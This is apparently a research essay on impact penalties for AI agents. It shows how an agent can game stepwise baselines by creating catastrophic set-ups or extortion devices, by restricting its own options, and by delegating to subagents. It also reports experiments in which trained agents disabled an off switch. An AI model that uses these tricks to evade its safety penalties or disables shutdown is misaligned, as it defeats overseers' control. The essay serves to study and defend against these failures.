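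The driving task itself put both cars in positions where inaction would be catastrophic. But an agent optimised against the property has a reason to look for such positions, and to create them if it can.

### A vessel that bursts if nobody tends it

In a constructed example, a pressure vessel stands in a storeroom beside stock worth 100. The agent earns a reward for charging the vessel and running it. Once charged, the vessel bursts after 12 untended steps and destroys all the stock. Running the vessel means venting steam, which stops the countdown for that step. Venting into the storeroom ruins 4 units of stock, while venting outdoors ruins none but takes slightly more effort. The agent can also shut the vessel down, which ends the danger.

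The harm property compares the value of the stock under a stepwise baseline. It truncates at zero and uses rollouts that look 10 steps ahead. The agent then does the following:

- It charges the vessel. After 10 further steps of inaction, the vessel still has 2 steps left, so the stock is worth 100 in both rollouts and the harm is 0.
- It waits for 4 steps, and the countdown falls from 12 to 8. The agent is doing nothing, so its action is the same as the baseline action and the harm is 0.
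- For 20 steps it vents steam into the storeroom, which holds the countdown at 8 and ruins 4 units of stock per step. If it now stopped acting, the vessel would burst after 8 steps. If it had done nothing instead of venting, the vessel would burst after 7. Both rollouts end with no stock, so the harm is 0 at every step.
- It shuts the vessel down with 20 units of stock left. In the baseline rollout the vessel bursts and nothing is left, so the shutdown counts as an improvement and the harm is 0.

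The stepwise harm adds up to 0. If the agent had never touched the vessel, the stock would still be worth 100, so the harm measured against the initial inaction baseline is 80. A sound verifier would prove that this policy meets a stepwise bound of $\varepsilon=0$.

The damage counts as no harm only because the agent waits until the burst is within the 10 steps of a rollout. If the agent had started venting into the storeroom straight after charging the vessel, neither rollout would have reached the burst, and each step would have counted as a harm of 4. Rollouts of 15 steps would catch this vessel, but an agent could use the same trick with any danger that takes longer to arrive than the rollouts last.

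### Complete rollouts

If the rollouts instead run to the end of the episode, charging the vessel counts as a harm of 100, because the vessel bursts in the rollout from the actual state but not in the baseline rollout. Nothing the agent does after that adds to the total. The last column of the table gives the stock that would remain at the end if the agent did nothing more.

| Steps | Action | Stock afterwards | Harm, 10-step rollouts | Harm, complete rollouts | Final stock if the agent then did nothing |
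|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| 1 | Charges the vessel | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2–5 | Waits | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–25 | Vents into the storeroom | falls to 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | Shuts the vessel down | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | | 0 | 100 | |

A careful agent that vents outdoors and keeps all the stock also gets a total of 100. Since the careful and careless runs have the same total, no margin $\varepsilon$ allows one and forbids the other. A margin below 100 forbids charging the vessel at all, and a margin of 100 or more lets the agent ruin the stock. With a penalty instead of a margin, the agent charges the vessel if the reward outweighs 100 units of harm, and then vents wherever it is easiest.

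The weighted average over future steps that Krakovna and colleagues use gives nearly the same result. If the weights are multiplied by 0.99 at each step, charging the vessel counts as about 89. The agent can then ruin 80 units of stock, which counts as about 0.14 in total, because the stock has only 7 or 8 steps left in either rollout and each venting postpones the burst by a step.

Complete rollouts remove one incentive to charge the vessel. Charging it incurs a penalty equal to the value of all the stock, so an agent that only wants to ruin the stock with a small penalty gains nothing by charging the vessel first. The property still fails to deter damage when the agent has another reason to charge the vessel.

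### The accounting identity

Both results follow from a short calculation. Take a deterministic world, and let $B(s)$ be the final utility if the agent does nothing from state $s$ until the end of the episode. The agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. At step $t$, the complete rollout from the actual state ends with utility $B(s_t)$. The baseline rollout starts at $s_{t-1}$, replaces the agent's action with a noop, and continues with noops. This is the same as doing nothing from $s_{t-1}$ on, so it ends with utility $B(s_{t-1})$. The loss at step $t$ is therefore

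$$\ell_t=B(s_{t-1})-B(s_t)$$

When we add up the losses, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t=B(s_0)-B(s_T)$$

Here $B(s_0)$ is the utility under the initial inaction baseline, and $B(s_T)$ is the utility the agent ends with, since no steps remain. The stepwise losses in $B$ therefore add up to the loss relative to inaction from the start. In the vessel example, charging it loses 100 and shutting it down gains 20, for a net loss of 80. If the world has chance events, the terms cancel in the same way for expected values.

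Truncation changes the total because it sets every gain to zero. If $G$ is the sum of all the rises in $B$ along the way, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\ell_t\}=B(s_0)-B(s_T)+G$$

Since $G$ is never negative, the truncated sum is an upper bound on the loss against initial inaction. A verifier that proves the truncated sum is at most $\varepsilon$ has therefore also proved that the agent leaves things at most $\varepsilon$ worse than if it had never acted. But the bound can be very loose. $G$ is 20 in the careless run and 100 in the careful run, which is why both runs total 100.

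The identity holds only if the rollouts are complete. Each ten-step rollout ends one step later than the one before it, and the world can change in between. In the vessel example, the burst first falls within the rollout during the second step of waiting. The agent does nothing in that step, so the property compares inaction with inaction, and the loss of 100 never counts against any action.

### Credit for undoing

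$G$ is the credit the agent does not get because of truncation. $B$ rises when the agent closes the front door, brakes at the red light or shuts down the vessel, each of which prevents a delayed effect of the agent's own earlier action. $B$ also rises when the robot lifts the vase off the belt, though the robot did not cause the vase to be there.

If a designer gives the agent credit for every rise in $B$, the stepwise sum equals the loss against initial inaction. The car then has a reason to brake, but netting also returns, because the robot can use its credit of 10 for the vase to cancel the loss of 8 for the lamp. Offsetting can also return if $B$ assigns value to the wrong things. For example, $B$ might measure how easily the agent could reach a state with a broken vase, which is one of the things relative reachability counts. The rescue lowers this $B$ and putting the vase back raises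 it, so the robot gets credit for putting it back.

If the designer withholds the credit, the robot can no longer cancel the loss of the lamp with an earlier rescue, but the car has no reason to brake. This is the trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. A measure computed only from changes in $B$ can't avoid it, because a rise in $B$ looks the same whether the agent is repairing its own damage or doing something unrelated. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start to catch delayed effects reliably. They accept that this allows offsetting and suggest using the task reward to discourage the harmful kind.

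As a compromise, a designer might let gains cancel earlier losses but not later ones. The property would keep a running total that rises with each loss, falls with each gain, and never drops below zero. The careless run with the vessel would then correctly end at 80 and the careful run at 0. If the robot saved the vase and then broke the lamp, the total would end at 8. But the robot could break the lamp first and then save the vase, which would return the total to 0. Keeping a separate total for each object would prevent this, but the designer would have to list everything that matters.

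#### The length of a step

How much credit the agent gets also depends on what counts as one action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where Turner first proposed attainable utility, penalizes each action separately and uses absolute values, so no later action can cancel an earlier penalty. The paper also shows that dividing a plan into finer steps never lowers the total penalty, by the triangle inequality ($|a+b|\le|a|+|b|$). Turner uses this to answer the worry that the penalties might be too lenient.

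Truncated losses obey the same inequality, which can make them too strict. If charging the vessel, running it and shutting it down were all one action, the careful version would have a harm of 0 and the careless version a harm of 80, as they should. When the same process is divided into 26 steps, both have a harm of 100. If a single action lasts the whole episode, the stepwise baseline becomes the initial inaction baseline. The length of a step therefore determines how quickly an agent must repair its own damage to get credit for the repair.

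### Threats and dependence

An agent could also make inaction catastrophic for people in order to get something from them. Whether the harm property detects this depends largely on who would have to act for the harm to occur.

Suppose an agent tells a shopkeeper that it will smash his window unless he pays. To carry out the threat, the agent would have to act again. In a discussion of whether an agent with an attainable utility penalty might extort people, Turner replied that such a threat isn't credible under inaction rollouts. The design in *Towards a New Impact Measure* evaluates each action by simulating the plan through that action, with the agent doing nothing for the remaining time. In this simulation, the agent never smashes the window, and people can respond to the threat by switching the agent off. That would greatly reduce what the agent can achieve and so incur a large penalty.

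This reply assumes that people in the simulation can tell that the agent will do nothing more. A frightened shopkeeper might pay anyway, but if the world model predicts this, the rollout includes his loss, which counts against the threat. If he pays only after the agent has come back three times, the loss counts against the third visit. If the rollouts are complete and the model of the shopkeeper is accurate, Turner's conclusion seems right for threats that depend on a later action.

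It doesn't carry over to threats that depend on inaction. Suppose the agent instead installs a device that will smash a window worth 200 in 12 days unless the agent disarms it. With 10-day rollouts, installing the device has a harm of 0. When 8 days remain, the agent disarms it for a payment of 50. The shopkeeper has lost 50, but he would have lost 200 if the agent had done nothing at that point, so the property counts the deal as an improvement. Measured against inaction from the start, the harm is 50. With complete rollouts, installing the device would have a harm of 200, even if the agent then disarmed it for free, as with the vessel.

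Inaction can also become catastrophic without any threat, because people come to depend on the agent. Suppose an agent takes over a town's flood pumps. At first, the old staff could step back in within an hour. After the agent has run the pumps well for two years, the town dismisses the staff, and now the town will flood if the agent stops. Any damage the agent does while running the pumps then looks small compared with a flood.

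With complete rollouts, the accounting identity still guarantees that the fall in $B$ counts against some action. It would count against the agent's last day of work before the town decided on the dismissals, even though the agent did nothing different that day, because the town would have kept its staff if the agent had stopped then. A world model that can't predict how the council will vote will miss this loss and show no harm on any day. By contrast, the villagers who gave up their ferry when an agent built them a bridge depend on the bridge but not on the agent, since the bridge remains standing if the agent does nothing.

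### Why ordinary driving looks like gaming

Doing nothing is safe while a car is parked, leads to a crash once the car is moving, and is safe again after it parks. $B$ changes in the same way when a careful agent charges the vessel, runs it and shuts it down. Flying an aircraft or controlling a chemical plant also involves long periods in which the agent can't safely stop. A property that depends only on $B$ can't distinguish these ordinary tasks from a deliberate set-up.

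Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction is often unsafe when a task requires continuous control. They consider this problem especially serious for the stepwise baseline, but the initial inaction baseline can fail too. If an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start leads to a crash, so almost anything the agent does will compare well.

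Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, accept an unsafe default, on the grounds that the agent didn't cause it. This is a good argument for the initial inaction baseline, at least when the car starts out parked, but a much weaker one for the stepwise baseline. A moving car will crash by default because the agent set it moving, so a stepwise baseline excuses the agent from an outcome it caused.

The stepwise baseline can also penalize the car for driving well. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post about agents that create other agents to avoid penalties, points out that inaction rollouts can repeatedly penalize the car for turning the wheel to stay on the road. Each turn replaces a crash at this bend with a crash further on, and a measure that counts every change will penalize that difference. The initial inaction baseline does not repeatedly penalize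 steering in this way. With the stepwise baseline, an agent on a winding road might be penalized at every bend for avoiding a crash but not for spilling the coffee.

Tuning the weight $\beta$ is unlikely to solve this. Lindner and colleagues describe environments that are very sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving. In these environments, the agent does nothing unless $\beta$ is small, and a small $\beta$ may be too weak to prevent real damage. They add that a designer who lowers $\beta$ in fixed steps may jump from an agent that never acts to one that acts unsafely.

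#### Letting the agent finish in the rollout

Lindner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the policy used in the rollout from the actual state. If the agent jumps, the rollout doesn't let it prepare for the landing, so every jump looks like a fall. They suggest using other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. This works well at the step where the agent charges the vessel. If the rollout from the actual state follows the agent's own policy while the baseline rollout still uses inaction, charging has a harm of 80 for the careless agent and 0 for the careful one.

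This method is also flawed, because it can count the same harm more than once. If the careless agent does nothing for three steps before charging the vessel, each of those steps also has a harm of 80, because its policy will lead to the damage. The property then counts the same harm four times.

The method also assumes that the agent can finish what it started. If people have to switch it off halfway, or it breaks down, the vessel bursts. Inaction rollouts include this danger, but as a certainty. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking down at each of the 25 steps for which the vessel stays charged, and nobody steps in, the expected loss in a careful run is about 2.5. That seems a more reasonable estimate of the danger than 0 or 100.

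### The check

To check for set-ups, the designer should ask whether the agent moves from states where inaction is safe to states where it is not. This means choosing a threshold $b$ for an acceptable final utility, computing $B$ for each state the policy passes through, and flagging every step at which

$$B(s_{t-1})\ge b\quad\text{and}\quad B(s_t)<b$$

In the vessel example with $b=90$, this test flags the step at which the agent charges the vessel. The rollouts should run to the end of the episode, or at least for longer than the slowest dangerous process in the model. With ten-step rollouts, the test would instead flag the second step of waiting. A designer who has only short rollouts should therefore check every state on the path, including those the agent reaches by waiting. The starting state also needs a check. If inaction is already unsafe there, as it is in the car that the agent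 takes over at speed, the agent may never cross the threshold and the test will flag nothing. With a known model and policy, a program can do this search.

A flag doesn't prove that the agent is gaming the baseline, since a car raises one every time it pulls out into traffic. For each flagged step, the designer should find out whether the agent could have done the task without entering the unsafe state, or could have left it sooner. The designer should also check whether anyone else could take over if the agent stopped. In the flood pump example, the town was in no danger while it still had staff who could run the pumps.

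The designer also needs to know whether the property still deters damage once inaction is unsafe. To test this, take two policies that enter the unsafe state in the same way and differ only in the damage they do there. For the vessel, the harm is:

| Comparison | Agent vents outdoors | Agent vents into the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, 10-step rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, complete rollouts | 100 | 100 |
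| Initial inaction | 0 | 80 |

A property that gives both policies the same score, whether low or high, provides no deterrent in that state. In such states the designer needs to compare the agent with a baseline other than inaction, such as a safe fallback policy of pulling over.

The test for interference won't detect an incentive to create set-ups. With the task reward removed, doing nothing always scores 0 under a stepwise penalty and no policy can score higher, so the property passes. An agent gains from a set-up only when it is rewarded for an action that would otherwise be penalized, so the test has to include such a reward.

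For example, we can remove the reward for running the vessel, set $\beta=1$, and give the agent a reward of 3 for every 4 units of stock it ruins, with or without the vessel. If it ruins the stock directly, its net reward is −1 each time. With ten-step rollouts, the agent can charge the vessel, wait, and then ruin stock for 20 steps without a penalty, for a total reward of 60. With complete rollouts, charging the vessel reduces its reward by 100, and the agent leaves both the vessel and the stock alone. If an agent charges the vessel only when it gains from damaging the stock, it is using the vessel to game the baseline.

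## Checking for self-restriction and delegation

In the vessel example, the agent changed what would happen to the stock if it stopped acting. Some harm properties also depend on what the agent itself could do, and an agent can lower its score by changing its own options. Attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could pursue other goals, and relative reachability are two such properties. Turner told Filan (2021) that he had wanted an agent to interact with the world while preserving its ability to do a range of things.

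What an agent can do depends on the agent as well as on the world. A robot can't put a vase on a shelf if the vase is broken or if its own gripper is locked. A measure of the robot's options may give the same number in both cases.

### A robot that blocks one of its own moves

Stuart Armstrong worked out an example in 2020. A robot on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing. It gets a reward $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The robot has an attainable utility penalty with a stepwise baseline and a single auxiliary goal, which gives $p$ the first time the robot stands on a red button. The red button doesn't affect the robot's actual reward and is only used to measure what the robot could do. From $n$ steps away, the robot could get at most $p\gamma^n$ on the auxiliary goal, so a move that changes the distance from $n$ to $m$ has a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n-\gamma^m|$.

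The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button, comes within 3 steps of it at a turning halfway along, and ends 7 steps away again. On the way to the turning, the terms for successive steps cancel and leave $p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$, and the way out from the turning adds the same amount. The long route takes 46 steps and leads the robot as far as 30 steps from the red button before bringing it back to 7. The total penalties are

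$$\text{short: } 2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)\qquad\text{long: } 2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})$$

Now suppose the robot can instantly block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, where $n$ is more than 30. It would then need $n+3$ turns to reach the red button, because it would have to wait at the turning until the block ends and then take three steps south. Blocking therefore has a penalty of $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{n+3})$. After that, the robot can walk the short route without further penalty, because its position in the corridor no longer affects how soon it could press the red button.

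With $\gamma=0.8$, $p=1$, $r=2$ and a block of 31 turns, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.336 | 0.605 | −0.269 |
| Long route | 0.0001 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Block south, then short route | 0.336 | 0.209 | 0.126 |

Without the block, the robot does best by standing still, but once the block is in place, it walks the route that the penalty had deterred it from. It passes the red button at the same distance and presses nothing on the way, so the block has only removed an option that the robot was never going to use.

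Under the stepwise baseline, the block lowers the robot's penalty. On the open route, the red button first becomes easier to reach and then harder, and the penalty includes both changes. With the block, the penalty includes only the initial loss of the option. The robot regains the option as the block runs down, but that would have happened even if the robot had done nothing, so the change is already part of the baseline.

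Armstrong says that blocking beats both routes, but this depends on the discount factor and the length of the block. At $\gamma=0.99$, the 31-turn block has a penalty of 0.22, while the open short route has one of only 0.076. A shorter block restores the advantage. With these distances 12 turns are enough, since the robot arrives after 8 and would need the other 4 to walk back to the turning. The penalty is then 0.072. If we write $x=\gamma^4$, the saving over the open short route is

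$$p\,\gamma^3(1-x)^2(2+x)$$

which is positive for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A robot that can choose how long to restrict itself always gains something in this world, although at $\gamma=0.99$ it gains very little.

Truncating the measure so that it counts only losses or only gains of ability doesn't reliably help. If it counts only losses, the penalty at $\gamma=0.8$ is 0.302 for the open short route and 0.209 for the 31-turn block. If it counts only gains, as a designer worried about power might prefer, the block has no penalty. Inaction rollouts of a fixed length cancel the advantage of a block that ends within the rollout, because the measure then evaluates the robot after it can move south again. But the robot can extend the block by the length of the rollout and reduce its penalty by as much as before.

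The starting-state and initial inaction baselines give the robot a similar incentive. In both, the baseline robot stays where it began, so the penalty at distance $n$ is $p\,|\gamma^7-\gamma^n|$ and recurs at every step. At $\gamma=0.8$, the penalties over the short route total about 1.04. The robot could avoid them all by keeping its southward move blocked for exactly the next four turns, renewing the block as it walked, so that it was always seven turns from the red button.

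### Why the robot wants to restrict itself

Armstrong calls this behaviour time-inconsistent: the agent's present preferences conflict with those it will have later. People usually restrict themselves to avoid a temptation they expect, as when a smoker throws away his cigarettes, but Armstrong's robot will never be tempted to go south. It restricts only what it could do if it were pursuing the auxiliary goal. In the example above, it would still give up as much as 0.126 of its reward for the restriction, so anybody who controlled the block could get it to sacrifice that much for something of no use to it.

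The stepwise baseline looks like the natural culprit, because it resets at every step. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong argues that the fault lies elsewhere. Let $\mu$ be the environment and $A$ the set of actions open to the agent. The penalty is then some function

$$f(\mu, A, s_t, s'_t)$$

Under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, nothing the agent does can change $s'_t$. If $f$ doesn't depend on $A$ either, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the state, and an agent maximising it has no reason to restrict itself. Under the stepwise baseline, $s'_t$ follows from the previous state, so $f$ depends on two successive states, which is quite common for a reward and gives the agent no reason to restrict itself either. The problem arises when $f$ depends on $A$, as it does in attainable utility, which is calculated using the best policy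 the agent could follow. The inconsistency comes from optimising over the agent's own policies, not from resetting the baseline.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that attainable utility gives a reward that depends on the state, and that agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. Armstrong's robot is an exception only because its block isn't part of the model of the world but still affects the penalty. If the model includes the block, the state needs an extra variable that records whether the robot can move south. The robot is then time-consistent by the usual definition, but its reward depends on that variable, which Shah says is intuitively not what we want.

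Armstrong accepts that the two descriptions are almost equivalent. A designer can keep "south" in the set of actions and define a state in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. The robot then puts its future self into that state instead of changing which actions are available, and it takes the same route for the same net reward.

Shah's version is still worth adopting because it represents the restriction in the model, where a verifier can find it. A program that searches the model can discover that the agent would benefit from a locked gripper or a broken wheel only if the model has a variable for it. The program can then measure this incentive, though not remove it, by comparing the penalty with and without the restriction.

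A restriction also has to be real to lower the score. If the robot could lift the block at any time, the best policy for reaching the red button would begin by lifting it, so the attainable value would hardly fall. A real restriction can be desirable, such as a robot locking its cutting blade before crossing a crowded room. One reader of Armstrong's example suggested that an agent might accept a general restriction in return for more power in one narrow area, and that people might sometimes want this.

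### Getting a helper to act

An agent can also delegate its work. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* examines an agent that can build a second robot (a "subagent") and have it get the reward. As before, the agent wants a robot to stand on the blue button, and the penalty depends on how soon the agent could get the red button pressed.

Delegating to a helper completely defeats the penalty under the basic stepwise baseline. If the agent's last action was a noop, the actual and baseline states are identical, and any deviation measure gives zero. So once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing for the rest of the episode and score zero whatever the helper does. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's options, so it also applies to a measure that counts broken vases. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* adds that the argument requires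 a world without chance events. Otherwise, the two states can differ by luck, and the score partly measures how random the world is.

The initial inaction baseline works better here because it doesn't include the helper's work. If the measure concerns only the state of the world, a broken vase counts the same whoever broke it. But a measure of the agent's power can fail to count what the helper makes possible. Suppose the agent starts 8 steps from the red button, and the measure penalizes it for being able to press the button sooner. At $\gamma=0.8$, standing next to the button would give the agent a penalty of $0.8-0.168=0.632$. If the helper stands there instead and the agent stays at its starting point, the agent still needs 8 steps, so the penalty is zero.

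Armstrong doubts that we can also count what the helper could do, though it seems natural to try. The helper might be just a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Much the same is true of a robot with a fixed program, because the program determines its path as firmly as momentum determines the boulder's.

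The agent gives up some control in exchange, because the penalty stays at zero only if the helper ignores orders such as a shout to go south. If the helper would obey, the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, and the measure would count that as the agent's own power.

The penalty also restricts the helper to some extent. If the helper's path crosses the red button, the agent's best way to earn the auxiliary reward is to wait for the helper to get there. The attainable value then rises as the helper approaches, and so does the penalty. But the penalty only keeps the helper from pressing the button, whereas it kept the agent from even becoming able to press it too soon, so it now limits outcomes rather than power.

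Armstrong uses a variant of the example to show how much weaker the new limit is. In this variant, the auxiliary reward arrives only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The helper can cross the button by staying on it for one extra turn. The agent can't do this itself without a penalty, because the penalty is calculated as if the agent would pursue the auxiliary reward and so wouldn't take the extra turn.

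A measure that penalizes losses of power works better. If the agent had to give the helper its own legs, it could no longer reach the red button, and the measure would count the loss. To keep its score down, the agent must build a helper that obeys it, so that it can still order the button pressed. A measure that penalizes changes in both directions requires both kinds of restraint, but a capable agent might manage this. Armstrong compares such an agent to somebody who carries little cash but keeps a bank card.

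The agent can evade the penalty without a helper. If it can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can pass the red button without ever being able to press it soon. Armstrong concludes that the general fault is defining a penalty by the agent's possible future actions, because the agent can then evade the penalty by restricting those actions. Delegation only gives the agent finer control over the restrictions.

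### How general the result is

*Subagents and impact measures* collects Armstrong's answers to the question of whether a helper can neutralise the penalty:

| What the measure penalizes | Stepwise baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whatever the agent could do | Yes | No |
| Too little power for the agent | Yes | No |
| Too much power for the agent | Yes | Mostly |

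He also considers three measures under initial inaction. "Twenty billion questions", from his earlier work, tracks the expected values of a great many facts about the world. Under it, an agent can build a helper without a penalty, but the penalty still applies to what the helper does. He gives the same answer for relative reachability, which requires the agent to keep enough power to reach many states. For attainable utility, he thinks an agent could probably build the helper and that doing so would mostly neutralise the penalty. One reader replied that relative reachability and attainable utility formally have the same flaw, since neither prevents excess power, but that the flaw matters more for attainable utility because its purpose was to limit power.

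These answers are not equally well supported. It follows from the definitions that a passive agent scores zero under the basic stepwise baseline, and that a helper makes no difference to a measure of the world alone under initial inaction. Armstrong claims a general mathematical result about how limits on the agent carry over to a helper. He shows only by example, in grid worlds with one auxiliary goal, that an agent can build and start a helper without a penalty.

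Armstrong conjectures in *In theory* that a capable agent could do the same elsewhere, with many auxiliary goals to keep balanced. A hostile helper would make the agent worse at an auxiliary goal, and a friendly one would probably make it better. He writes that it would be surprising if no helper in between left the agent exactly as able as before. The helper needs to strike this balance for only one goal at a time, provided it can tell which goal the agent is pursuing. A reader objected that this amounts to reading the agent's mind, which the standard formalism excludes. Armstrong answered that the helper only has to respond to how the agent moves. His argument is plausible but not a proof. However, the agent doesn't need a perfect balance, since any useful action would probably have some penalty and the helper only has to have a smaller one.

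Turner replies by making the agent's own task the auxiliary goal. The agent's attainable reward is then the most it could earn on its task under any policy the calculation considers. Those policies include the one it actually follows, so the attainable reward is at least as much as the agent will earn. A helper that earns the agent much more reward must therefore raise the attainable reward, and a measure that penalizes gains will count the increase. This stops the agent from balancing the helper's effects while still gaining reward from them. It does less for a harm property, because a helper can earn the ordinary reward and break a lamp on the way without raising the agent's attainable reward.

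### Whether rollouts solve it

Krakovna objected that the stepwise baseline without rollouts is an unfair target, since it misses every delayed effect and not just a helper's. With inaction rollouts, the property compares a future in which the helper exists and the agent does nothing with a future in which nobody built the helper. In her view, the toy example escapes this comparison for two reasons. The auxiliary reward requires the agent itself to press the red button, and the helper never goes there. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that any helper would achieve. For example, one goal could pay for reaching any state other than the one just before the helper's creation. In a world that otherwise stands still, only the future with the helper earns this reward, so creating the helper has a penalty. (In a world with a moving conveyor belt, both futures would earn it, and the designer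 would need a more careful choice.)

Armstrong partly agreed. Rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into something like an initial inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the helper. The agent does nothing in both the rollout and reality, so the helper can't behave well in one and badly in the other, and is never completely free. But limits on the helper's power still become limits only on outcomes. For example, the helper is not allowed to press the red button, but it can still acquire the ability to teleport there.

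His other answer was that the penalty for creating the helper must exceed the penalties the agent avoids afterwards by doing nothing and scoring zero at every step. A designer who wants the agent to act must set the weight $\beta$ low enough for some useful plan to be worthwhile, and building a helper may incur a smaller penalty than any safe plan. Krakovna accepted that this comparison matters and that an agent could benefit from the switch on a winding road, where the stepwise baseline penalizes it at every bend.

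The accounting identity for complete rollouts shows that Armstrong's worry also applies to a harm property based on people's utility. If the robot itself saves the vase, worth 10, and breaks the lamp, worth 8, the truncated stepwise harm is 8, because the gain from the rescue isn't counted. Suppose it instead starts a helper that will do both. Doing nothing would leave 8 before that action and 10 after it, since the helper carries on. The harm is then $\max\{0,\,8-10\}=0$, because delegation combines the rescue and the breakage into one action, within which the gain can cancel the loss.

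With the pressure vessel, the same compression makes the score more accurate. Starting a helper that charges the vessel, runs it carefully and shuts it down has a harm of 0, while starting a careless helper has a harm of 80. An agent that did the work itself would score 100 either way. An honest agent therefore also has a reason to delegate, which makes delegation less reliable as a warning sign for an auditor. In the lamp case, counting harm separately for each object removes the advantage of delegating, because the helper then scores 8, as the robot did.

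All of this assumes that the world model can predict the helper. If the helper is more capable than anything the model can simulate, the rollout from the actual state may show nothing happening.

### The check

The check for self-restriction tests whether the score changes when only the agent's unused options change. The same policy runs twice in the model, the second time with one action disabled that the policy never takes on that path and everything else unchanged. What happens to people and objects is the same in both runs, so a property that measures harm should give the same score. In Armstrong's world, the short walk scores 0.605 when the southward move is open and 0 when the robot begins with it blocked. Including the penalty for imposing the block raises the second score only to 0.209. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues passes this check, provided that disabling the action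 doesn't change the default action or its consequences.

If the property fails, the designer should add the agent's possible restrictions to the state and see whether the best policy ever imposes one. An agent that disables something it wasn't going to use, shortly before a step that would otherwise incur a penalty, is probably doing so to improve its score. The locked blade is different because the restriction also prevents an accident.

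To test for delegation, the designer compares two runs that end in the same damage. In the first, the agent does the damage itself. In the second, it starts a process that does the damage while the agent stands idle. Under the basic stepwise baseline, the second run gets a lower harm score because idleness always scores zero. Under complete rollouts, its score may be lower because gains and losses fall within one action. The designer should also look for long stretches in which the agent does nothing while the world gets worse, and trace each back to the action that started the process.

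A property that passes the first check has a score that doesn't depend on unused options, so it can't penalize an agent for acquiring dangerous abilities that it has not yet used. Penalizing this was one of the reasons for measuring options at all. A designer who wants to keep that protection could have the score computed for a fixed set of options, whatever the agent has since done to itself. A reader of *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* pointed out that whether this works depends on who computes the score. An outside evaluator can ignore the agent's restrictions on itself. But if the evaluator takes them into account, the agent could in principle announce that it will only ever follow the policy with the lowest penalty. If the evaluator believed the agent, it would leave every other option out of the calculation.

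## Running the checks on trained agents

The claim that agents will use set-ups, self-restriction and delegation rests on definitions and worked examples. Two groups of researchers also found experimental evidence of interference and offsetting when they trained agents with penalties of this kind between 2018 and 2020.

### The vase and sushi experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared all three baselines in the 2018 paper that introduced the vase and sushi examples, which they revised in 2019. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates with experience. Each agent played 10,000 episodes. It chose actions at random at first, then gradually less randomly, and in the last 1,000 episodes it always took the action with the highest estimate.

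The researchers combined each baseline with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They ran the last two with both truncated and absolute differences. They ran each measure with a discount of 0.99 per step and without discounting, except attainable utility, which they ran only with the discount because it had trouble converging otherwise. They used inaction rollouts with the stepwise baseline.

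Each world had a performance score, hidden from the agent, on which 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 meant the bad behaviour. For every penalty in every world, the researchers tried eight values of the weight $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the value that gave the best score. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table lists the measures under which agents showed the bad behaviour.

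| Bad behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the sushi off the belt | Relative reachability, attainable utility | None | None |
| Putting the vase back on the belt | None | All discounted measures, all absolute differences | None |
| Pushing a box into a corner | Unreachability | Unreachability | Unreachability |
| Disabling an off switch | None | Truncated relative reachability, truncated attainable utility | Not run |

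Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. The penalties that failed in these worlds lowered the score to 0, so the penalties themselves caused the interference and the offsetting.

The entry for truncated, discounted attainable utility is less certain than it appears in the table, because agents trained with it put the vase back only some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues found this surprising and thought the learning had probably not converged.

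Unreachability passed the sushi test only because its penalty had no influence on the agent's choices. The starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. In the box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner. Both this push and the alternative are irreversible and get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shortest path. Changing the baseline doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from the deviation measure.

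Choosing the weight by the hidden score makes the failures stronger evidence than the successes. Interference and offsetting persisted even at the best of eight weights. A success shows only that at least one of the eight weights worked, and a designer who can't see the hidden score might not find one that works.

### The off switch

*Conservative Agency* tested attainable utility in five gridworlds. In each, the agent could do one bad thing: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 from a hidden score if it did the bad thing. The attainable utility penalty used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, whose values an agent learned over 6,000 episodes. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect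 model of the world.

The full design combined the stepwise baseline, rollouts and absolute differences, and it passed in all five worlds. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

- With the initial inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back.
- With the starting-state baseline, it stopped the pallet and disabled the off switch.
- With truncation, it disabled the off switch.
- Without a planning model, and so without rollouts, it disabled the off switch.

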